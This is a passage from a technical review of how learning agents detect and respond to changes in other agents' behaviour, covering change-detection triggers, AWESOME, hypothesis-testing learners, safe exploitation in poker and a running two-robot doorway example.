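For a fixed number of changes, the average extra loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. This bound limits prediction error, not lost reward, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that, with an unfamiliar partner, the agent does no worse than if it responded to the most similar partner from training.

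The paper's agent, TALENTS, gets its candidates by sorting recorded games of Overcooked into clusters with similar play, then trains a response to each cluster. In one test, the researchers replaced its partner halfway through a game. TALENTS adapted, while a version without the sharing step kept its old belief and scored less in the second half. In another study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents, and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the two other agents. That study compared complete agents, so it does not show how much the sharing step contributed. The researchers also acknowledge that TALENTS can adapt only to partners that behave much like those in its training data.

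### Why the alarm and the update should be separate

An observer needs less evidence to reject an old model than to trust a new one. Suppose the old model gave the other robot a 0.8 probability of yielding, but the robot has yielded at 10 of the last 20 meetings. The new estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.11 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.72. The interval excludes 0.8, so the observer can reject the old model. But it still includes values above 2/3, where going first would be right. If the robot kept yielding half the time, the observer would need about 35 meetings in total before the whole interval lay below 2/3.

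Schlor and colleagues build this distinction into a controller for a machine. A Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty after each measurement, continually re-estimates the machine's parameters. The controller itself keeps using a fixed model. The procedure has three stages:

1. The system measures the distance between the filter's estimate *ẑ* and the fixed model *z*\*, relative to the uncertainty *P*. It raises an alarm if (*ẑ* − *z*\*)ᵀ*P*⁻¹(*ẑ* − *z*\*) exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. This limits the risk of a false alarm to a chosen level at each check.
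2. After an alarm, it starts an experiment. It moves the machine in ways that should reduce the uncertainty most, while keeping it within its safety limits.
3. When the uncertainty is small enough, it ends the experiment and replaces the model.

They tested this in a simulation of an electric motor whose load changed twice in 3,000 steps. Each change led to a 200-step experiment. The table gives the average squared error, in thousandths, of the model the controller was using.

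| | Update after an experiment | Update at every step | Never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the experiments | 1.07 | 3.32 | 6.58 |
| Whole simulation | 4.36 | 3.20 | 7.12 |

Updating at every step gave a poor model even when the motor had not changed, because data from steady operation contain little information about the motor's parameters, so the estimate drifted. The triggered method was far more accurate outside the experiments. Over the whole simulation it did worse than updating at every step, because the controller had to use the old model during each experiment. By these figures, it would have done better overall if the changes had been more than about 2,300 steps apart.

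An observer of another agent can probe that agent instead of running the experiment. As soon as the alarm goes off, the observer can switch from acting on the old model to a cautious policy, without changing the model until it has better data.

### Updating too slowly

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that assumes its partner is stable. The observer is a language model that rates its partner on eight traits, such as reliability and trustworthiness, after every round and uses the ratings to choose its next action. Its instructions are to look for dominant patterns and not to dwell on isolated events.

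The researchers paired the small model Qwen3-8B with programmed partners for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, in which both players gain most if they cooperate. In one test, the partner changed at round 25, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. The table gives F1 scores for judging whether the partner was competent and cooperative. The baseline agent saw the same history but did not write trait ratings.

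| Game and trait | No change: baseline | No change: with ratings | After a change: baseline | After a change: with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The change made both agents less accurate. In the stag hunt, it removed the advantage of the ratings, and the agent that used them also chose the best action less often than the baseline. After a partner stopped cooperating, agents often kept proposing cooperative plans for several rounds, citing the earlier evidence. This is unsurprising, because for an agent that counts all rounds equally, most rounds show the old behaviour until the last one.

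Slow updating helps when the partner is erratic but has not changed. With partners that departed from their usual behaviour 15 per cent of the time, the F1 score for cooperation in the stag hunt was 0.80 with ratings and 0.34 without. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest giving recent rounds more weight, using a sliding window, or asking the model whether its partner has changed. They did not test these remedies, and the first two would reduce the protection against noise.

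### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

A safe policy earns an acceptable reward however the other agent behaves. At the doorway, waiting is safe because it always earns 0. AWESOME retreats to an equilibrium strategy for a similar reason. But by playing safe, the observer gives up whatever it could have gained from an accurate model.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker agent that starts from a fixed policy close to equilibrium, called the anchor, and departs from it to exploit an opponent's habits. A budget limits the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the anchor over a session. Before each departure, the agent estimates how much it could lose now and how much that part of the budget might earn if saved for later. It also compares the opponent's recent actions with the longer record, and a large enough difference raises an alarm. The agent returns to the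 anchor after an alarm or when the budget runs out. An alarm does not refill the budget, so an opponent cannot make the agent exceed it by changing strategy repeatedly.

If the total return always lies between −*U* and *U*, a budget of *B* nats guarantees that the agent's expected return stays within *U*√(2*B*) of the anchor's. This limit is loose, since a budget of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 0.2*U*. In tests on Leduc, a very small form of poker, the agent gained 0.072 over the anchor against weak opponents and lost only 0.013 against the worst opponent. An agent that played the best response to its model gained 0.110 against weak opponents but lost 0.185 in the worst case.

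Hu and colleagues then changed the opponent's behaviour partway through. The table compares their agent with OX-Search, the strongest search-based method they tested. Figures for OX-Search are in brackets. Regret measures the value lost after the change. Recovery is the number of hands the agent took to consistently beat the anchor's result again. The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a detector ranks a random case with a change above a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance.

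| Change in the opponent | Regret | Recovery (hands) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, from tight to loose play | 0.044 (0.071) | 8.6 (16.8) | 0.88 (0.77) |
| Abrupt, from aggressive to passive play | 0.049 (0.077) | 9.8 (18.2) | 0.87 (0.76) |
| Gradual, over 20 to 40 hands | 0.033 (0.057) | 8.1 (15.3) | 0.86 (0.74) |
| Bait-and-switch | 0.058 (0.096) | 11.9 (22.5) | 0.90 (0.80) |

The bait-and-switch caused the largest losses even though it was the easiest change to detect, which suggests that much of the damage happens before any detector can respond. Removing the change detector lengthened the average recovery from 8.9 to 24.9 hands and nearly tripled the worst-case loss, to 0.036. Removing the cumulative budget raised the worst-case loss to 0.051. The detection score does not show how many hands passed between false alarms at the threshold the agent used.

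### Relearn now or wait for 20 more meetings?

Suppose an alarm has just gone off at the doorway. The other robot either still yields with probability 0.8 or has changed to 0.5, and its behaviour does not depend on what the observer does. The observer can see its actions even while waiting. It has three options:

- replace the model with 0.5 immediately, and therefore wait at every meeting;
- keep going first for 20 more meetings, then decide which model to use;
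- wait for 20 meetings while watching, then decide.

The right choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If the robot changes once every 500 meetings on average and a trigger raises a false alarm every *F* meetings, the share of real alarms is roughly *F*/(*F* + 500). This share is 24 per cent for a trigger that fires after three refusals in a row, 61 per cent for one that fires after four, and 95 per cent for the CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000.

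Any mistake lasts until another alarm corrects it. With the same CUSUM threshold, an observer that wrongly adopts 0.5 takes about 36 meetings to notice and loses 14.3 points, while one that wrongly keeps 0.8 takes about 31 meetings and loses 15.5. Over the 20 extra meetings, going first loses 10 points in total if the robot has changed, and waiting loses 8 if it has not. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the observer would adopt 0.5 if the robot yielded in 13 or fewer of the 20 meetings. It would be wrong 9 per cent of the time if the robot had not changed, and 6 per cent of the time if it had.

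The table gives the expected loss in points, using the best cut-off for each row.

| Trigger | Chance that the alarm is real | Replace the model now | Go first for 20 more | Wait and watch for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusals in a row | 24% | 10.9 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Four refusals in a row | 61% | 5.6 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| CUSUM, threshold ln 1000 | 95% | 0.7 | 9.9 | 0.7 |

After three refusals, the observer should carry on and collect more data. Ignoring the alarm would lose 3.7 points, so collecting the extra data improves the result by only about half a point. After four refusals, the observer should immediately stop going first but not yet replace the model. After the CUSUM alarm, replacing the model immediately is as good as watching first. The observer should stop going first during the 20 meetings whenever the chance of a real change is above 44 per cent, because the average probability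 of yielding is then below 2/3.

An observer that sees only its own rewards learns nothing by waiting, so the third option is unavailable to it. Replacing the model is also riskier for this observer, because if the alarm was false, no later alarm will reveal the mistake. The observer will keep losing 0.4 points per meeting until it probes by going first.

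## When both agents are learning

In the examples so far, the other agent changed independently of the observer or in response to a probe. If the other agent also keeps updating a model of the observer, each update by the observer can change the behaviour it has just learned. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes this feedback loop as inescapable when agents learn about each other.

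Suppose the other robot at the doorway has the same payoffs, starting model and trigger as the observer. Each expects the other to yield with probability 0.8, so both go first and collide. With a CUSUM threshold of ln 1000, both alarms go off after eight collisions, when each robot has lost 16 points. Each concludes that the other never yields and starts to wait, so each then sees the other yield at every meeting. Once their triggers detect this change, both go first again and the cycle restarts. Each model was accurate for the stretch of play it came from but became wrong when the robots acted on it, so neither robot has a fixed yielding probability for the other to estimate.

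Learning can also fail without this symmetry. Young describes a theorem from 2001 about players who know their own payoffs but only know that the others' payoffs come from a continuous range. If all of them plan ahead and always choose the best action given their forecasts, there is a positive probability that at least one never learns to predict the others. If the range is narrow enough, this failure is certain. The theorem may not hold if the payoffs come from a known finite list, or if the players only approximately optimise.

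### AWESOME and its two hypotheses

The usual target for such learners is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. With equal payoffs, the doorway problem has three equilibria: the observer goes first and the other robot waits, the other robot goes first and the observer waits, or each yields at random with probability 2/3.

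*AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) uses an equilibrium as a fixed point that learners can return to. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". An agent is stationary if its action probabilities stay the same. The algorithm divides play into epochs.

1. Before play begins, it computes an equilibrium. It starts by playing its own part, on the hypothesis that everyone else is playing theirs.
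2. At the end of each epoch, it compares how often each player took each action with the equilibrium probability. If any difference exceeds a threshold ε_e, it rejects the hypothesis, picks an action at random and plays only that.
3. Its hypothesis is now that everyone is stationary. After allowing one epoch for adjustment, it compares each player's frequencies with those of the epoch before. If any has moved by more than ε_s, it forgets everything and restarts with its equilibrium strategy.
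4. If another action would have earned significantly more against the last epoch's frequencies, it switches to that action.

Both comparisons include the algorithm's own actions. Suppose the two robots have agreed on the equilibrium in which each yields with probability 2/3, and the observer happens to yield at only 50 of 100 meetings. The other robot will conclude that the observer has left the equilibrium. If the observer ignored its own record, it would carry on as before while the other robot moved to step 3. Because both robots apply the same test to the same record, they reject the hypothesis together.

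Under this rule, a switch in step 4 also soon causes a restart, because it changes the algorithm's own frequencies. The algorithm therefore settles only when the action it picked at random in step 2 is good enough to keep. Against a stationary robot at the doorway, this happens at least half the time.

### Why the epochs must get longer

If the epoch length and thresholds never changed, a correct hypothesis would eventually fail the test by chance. With epochs of 100 meetings and a threshold of 0.15, a robot that really yields with probability 2/3 fails about once in 700 epochs, so the algorithm would keep restarting and never converge. It would also usually fail to detect that a robot yields with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, although going first against that robot loses an average of 0.2 per meeting.

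Conitzer and Sandholm therefore tighten the thresholds towards zero and lengthen the epochs fast enough that false rejections become ever rarer. In the schedule they use for their proof, epoch *t* lasts

*N*ₜ = *A* / [(1 − 2^(−1/*t*²)) ε*ₜ*²]

rounds, where *A* is the number of actions summed over all players and ε*ₜ* is the threshold for the equilibrium test. The doorway has *A* = 4. If ε*ₜ* is 1/*t*, the first epoch lasts 8 meetings, the fifth about 3,700 and the tenth about 58,000. After any restart, a correct equilibrium hypothesis then has at least a 32 per cent chance of surviving forever, so sooner or later it will.

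Much of this length comes from using Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a loose bound on chance deviations. With Hoeffding's inequality, about 320 meetings in the tenth epoch would be enough to give the equilibrium test the same guaranteed risk.

With probability 1, AWESOME converges to a best response if all the other players eventually become stationary, and to a Nash equilibrium if all the players use AWESOME. That equilibrium may not be the one they computed. At the doorway, for example, the robots might reject the random equilibrium by chance, and then one might happen to choose to go first and the other to wait, which leaves neither with a reason to change.

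The proofs assume that the players repeat a single game with no changing state, know its payoffs, see one another's actions and can all compute the same equilibrium. They do not cover an opponent that learns by another method and never settles. They also give no limit on how long convergence takes, although Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) report experiments that suggest it is fast in practice.

### Keeping a model until it fails

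An observer that does not know the other robot's payoffs cannot compute an equilibrium in advance. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents can do without this knowledge. In the simplest version, each agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw a model of the other agent's action probabilities at random.
2. Play a smoothed best response to it, which favours the best actions but gives every action some probability.
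3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/*s*.
4. During a test, record the other agent's action frequencies over the next *s* rounds. If they differ from the model by more than a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the model and return to step 2.

An ε-equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own. For any finite game and any ε above zero, the agents play an ε-equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time if *s* is large enough and τ is small enough. If they increase *s* and reduce τ slowly enough over time, the probability that they are close to an exact equilibrium approaches 1.

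The agents cannot tell when they have reached an equilibrium, but they stay near one because they take much longer to leave it than to find it. When both models are accurate, each agent is responding well to what the other does, and they leave the equilibrium only if one of them mistakenly rejects its model. When a model is wrong in a way that matters, the agent using it soon rejects it and draws another.

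Suppose two agents with wrong models need 50 tests on average to find a pair of models that fit each other, and a correct model fails one test in 10,000. With both agents testing, the good pair lasts about 5,000 tests, so they spend only about 1 per cent of the time away from equilibrium. Since the error rate falls exponentially with *s*, doubling *s* could reduce false rejections to about one in 100 million, but each test, and therefore the search, would take twice as long.

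*Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (Norman, 2012) applies the same argument to a model economy and sets out the conditions it requires. The probabilities of rejecting a correct model and of keeping a wrong one must both fall exponentially as the sample grows. The agents must use roughly similar amounts of data, and the next model drawn must have some chance of coming from any region of the model space. The smoothing also matters, because the occasional suboptimal actions it produces eventually test beliefs about situations that good play would avoid.

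The agent draws its next model at random because, if both agents moved straight to the model that best fitted the last test, they could chase each other in a cycle, as the doorway robots did. Young also cites a proof that, if each agent ignores the others' payoffs, no rule based only on a fixed number of recent rounds reaches equilibrium in every game. The result does not apply to Foster and Young's agents, because they also remember the model they last drew.

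### How slow the search can be

Play can be near equilibrium 99 per cent of the time over an unlimited future and still take a very long time to get there. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives figures for a related method in which an agent sees only its own payoffs. The agent sometimes acts at random, and it draws a new strategy if one of these trial actions gave a markedly higher payoff than its usual play. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 to be within 0.1 of equilibrium at least 90 per cent of the time, the proof requires about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds between revisions. The method may well work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

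Some of the slowness is unavoidable. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) covers all methods in which agents see one another's actions but not one another's payoffs. It proves that when each agent has two actions, the number of rounds needed to reach even an approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For two agents with *N* actions each, it can grow as a power of *N*. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), later work raised this power to almost 2, so the two agents may need nearly as many rounds as there are entries in a payoff table. These limits concern the hardest large games and do not rule out fast learning by two robots with two actions each at a doorway.

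### Replacing beliefs when payoffs are low

When a game has several equilibria, Foster and Young's result does not indicate which one the agents will usually play. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, add a rule that favours some of them. Each player keeps its strategy fixed for an epoch of *T* rounds and then, with some probability, tests its belief about the others. It rejects the belief if the observed frequencies are further from it than

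τ + √(*k* ln(2/α) / 2*T*),

where *k* is the number of action combinations open to the others and α is the acceptable risk of error. After a rejection, it draws a new belief at random. If the belief passes, the player may still replace it, with probability ξ^*f*(*U*). Here *U* is the player's expected payoff, *f* is an increasing function that the player chooses, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. A player with a low payoff therefore gives up a sound belief more often.

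As ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time in the approximate equilibria where the least satisfied player is as satisfied as possible, because that player is usually the one who breaks up an equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Each player averages 4 in the stag equilibrium and 3 in the other two equilibria. If *f*(*U*) = *U* and ξ = 0.1, a player replaces a sound belief after one test in 10,000 in the stag equilibrium and after one in 1,000 in the other two. The stag equilibrium therefore lasts about ten times as long as the others, and a smaller ξ would increase that ratio.

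At the doorway this rule gives little guidance, because the worse-off robot earns 0 in all three equilibria.

Yang and Wu require both kinds of testing error to be much rarer than these voluntary changes, which makes the epochs long. In the stag hunt with ξ = 0.1, an epoch would last at least 7,600 rounds even if the players only had to detect errors that exceed the tolerance by 0.1. Yang and Wu prove theorems and work through small examples, but they do not simulate how quickly the players reach the favoured equilibrium.

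A player can also exploit the rule. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together. The first gets a payoff of 2 at the opera and 1 at the football, and the second gets 1 and 2. If both use *f*(*U*) = *U*, they spend most of their time in the two equilibria, where they go to the same event. Suppose the second player makes itself slightly harder to satisfy by subtracting 0.1 from its payoff before deciding whether to explore. The lower of the two players' values is then 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the football, so in the long run they nearly always go to the football, which the second player prefers.

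### Opponents that exploit the trigger

An agent that knows how the observer updates can teach it a false model. Suppose the other robot at the doorway again has the same payoffs and refuses to yield eight times in a row. It loses 16 points and sets off the observer's alarm. The observer concludes that the robot never yields, and waits from then on. The robot then earns a point at every meeting, so it recovers its losses after 16 more meetings. It might well have yielded if the observer had continued to go first, but the observer can't discover this while it keeps waiting.

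A rival can also learn to stay just below the threshold. If the observer waits for three refusals in a row, the rival could refuse twice, yield once and repeat, and the observer would lose an average of 1 point per meeting. The CUSUM designed for a fall to 0.5 is much harder to exploit. The rival could refuse the first seven times, and the observer would lose 14 points, but the rival would then have to yield about 66 per cent of the time to avoid an alarm. At that rate the observer loses less than 0.02 points per meeting by going first.

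AWESOME's long epochs also make the observer easier to exploit by deception. A robot could yield for ten epochs and then stop yielding, and the observer would keep colliding with it until the next check, tens of thousands of meetings later under the schedule above. The bait-and-switch in the poker experiments showed that an observer that may face deception needs a limit on its losses as well as a trigger for updating its model.

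### Regret against an opponent that switches policies

*Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents TSMG, an algorithm meant to let an observer adapt quickly enough to resist such teaching. TSMG assumes that the opponent follows one fixed policy for a time and then switches to another. At the start of each epoch, the observer uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one model at random according to its current belief and plays the best response to it. It also compares the opponent's action frequencies in each state between the last two epochs. If the difference in any state exceeds a threshold, the observer returns to its initial belief.

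They measure regret, the reward lost compared with an ideal player that knows every policy and switching time in advance. If the opponent uses ℓ policies over *T* steps, the expected regret is at most of the order of

ℓ + √(ℓ*T* log(*T* log *T*)).

No algorithm can do better than the order of √(ℓ*T*) in the worst case, so this is close to the best possible. If the number of policies stays the same and the game lasts four times as long, total regret roughly doubles and regret per step roughly halves.

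The bound holds only if each policy lasts long enough for the observer to learn it and each switch is large enough to detect. The observer must also know its rewards and the rules of the environment, its family of models must include the opponent's policies, and one starting state must keep recurring. The right threshold depends on quantities the observer does not know. The ideal player faces the same sequence of opponent policies as the observer, so the bound leaves out any reward the observer could have gained by changing how the opponent behaves. This omission is serious when the opponent is learning.

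In simulations with six policies over 100,000 steps, TSMG had lower regret than both the same learner without resets and a version that reset on a fixed schedule. In a grid game, its regret was less than half that of either alternative. In a repeated game like the opera-or-football one, TSMG's regret grew almost in proportion to time. A version that compared fitted models instead of raw frequencies did better. The detection threshold was 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. A fall in the doorway robot's yielding probability from 0.8 to 0.5 is only 0.6 on this scale, so the designer would have to choose a lower threshold to detect it.

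### Reasoning about an opponent that models the observer

An opponent that keeps adapting may still be predictable if the observer can work out what it believes. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, build this idea into Bayes-ToMoP, an extension of the Bayesian policy reuse behind BPR+. (ToM stands for "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think.)

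The observer keeps the usual belief over the opponent's strategies, β(*j*). It also keeps a belief about which policy the opponent expects the observer to use. From this second belief it works out the opponent's best response, *ĵ*, and combines the two:

new weight of *j* = (1 − *c*) β(*j*) + *c* if *j* = *ĵ*, and (1 − *c*) β(*j*) otherwise.

Suppose the observer gives the courteous type a weight of 0.6 and the hurried type 0.4, but works out that the other robot will hurry because it expects the observer to wait. With *c* = 0.5, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7.

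The confidence *c* rises while the observer's recent win rate is steady or improving, and falls when the win rate falls. If the win rate drops to 70 per cent or lower, the observer stops using the prediction, or resumes using it if it had already stopped. This lets it deal with simple opponents that have no model of it.

The table gives win rates in a simulated soccer game. DRON is a neural network that combines several learned responses.

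| Opponent | Bayesian policy reuse | DRON | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the observer with Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| Switches at random among fixed strategies | 99.4% | 76.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Alternates between these two kinds of behaviour | 66.3% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

Ordinary policy reuse wins half its games against an opponent that uses the same method, because neither can anticipate the other. Bayes-ToMoP wins nearly all its games against that opponent. Against simpler opponents, its win rate is about 1 percentage point lower than that of ordinary policy reuse, because it takes longer to recognise them.

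These results favour an observer that reasons exactly one step further than its opponent. An opponent that reasoned one step further than the observer should be able to exploit it in the same way. The opponent also chose from six strategies for which the observer already had trained responses. When Yang and colleagues introduced an unknown strategy, the observer noticed it and learned a response, but they assumed the opponent would not change while the observer was learning. The method is for two-player competitive games, where the observer can infer the opponent's reward from its own.

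### What a cooperative partner can do

Two robots that want to work together can make themselves easier to model, most simply by announcing a change. None of these studies tested announcements, but DiGiovanni and Tewari's proof suggests how much they would help. The largest part of their regret bound is the same as for an observer that knows the switching times, so the detection delay matters little over a very long game, though it can matter a lot over a shorter one. In their simulations, a delay of up to two epochs after each of five switches could take up 25,000 of the 100,000 steps.

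At the doorway, if the other agent announced a fall from 0.8 to 0.5, it would save the observer a delay of about 31 meetings, or 15 points. The observer could check the announcement by waiting and watching. If it was true, about 13 meetings would give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If it was false, the observer would lose about 5 points by waiting that long.

A partner can also keep its strategy fixed while the other agent collects data. All the methods for mutual learning described here depend on this. Yang and Wu's method and AWESOME also use common epochs, so that no sample mixes two strategies. An agent can avoid switching back and forth between equally good actions by changing only when the gain is significant.

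The agents don't have to revise their strategies at the same moment. Foster and Young's guarantee for regret testing still holds if each agent revises only some of the times its test fails, or if the agents use different amounts of data. At the doorway, the cycle continues because both robots update at once. If they took turns, one robot would start to wait after the collisions, and the other would find that its model was now right and keep going first.

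Partners can also agree on an equilibrium before they start. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) treats this as implausible for independent players, but the designer of a fleet of robots can build the agreement in. Robots from different makers could also reach one, because checking a proposed equilibrium takes very little communication, as Babichenko and Rubinstein point out, although finding one can take a great deal. One robot might propose that they take turns going first. Each would only have to confirm that it could not do better by breaking the arrangement, and each would earn an average of 0.5 points per meeting.

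A fixed rule like this is also easier to monitor than a random one. If each robot yields with probability 2/3, a correct model will sometimes fail a test by chance. If they take turns yielding and their sensors work, a single refusal by the robot whose turn it is shows that something has changed.
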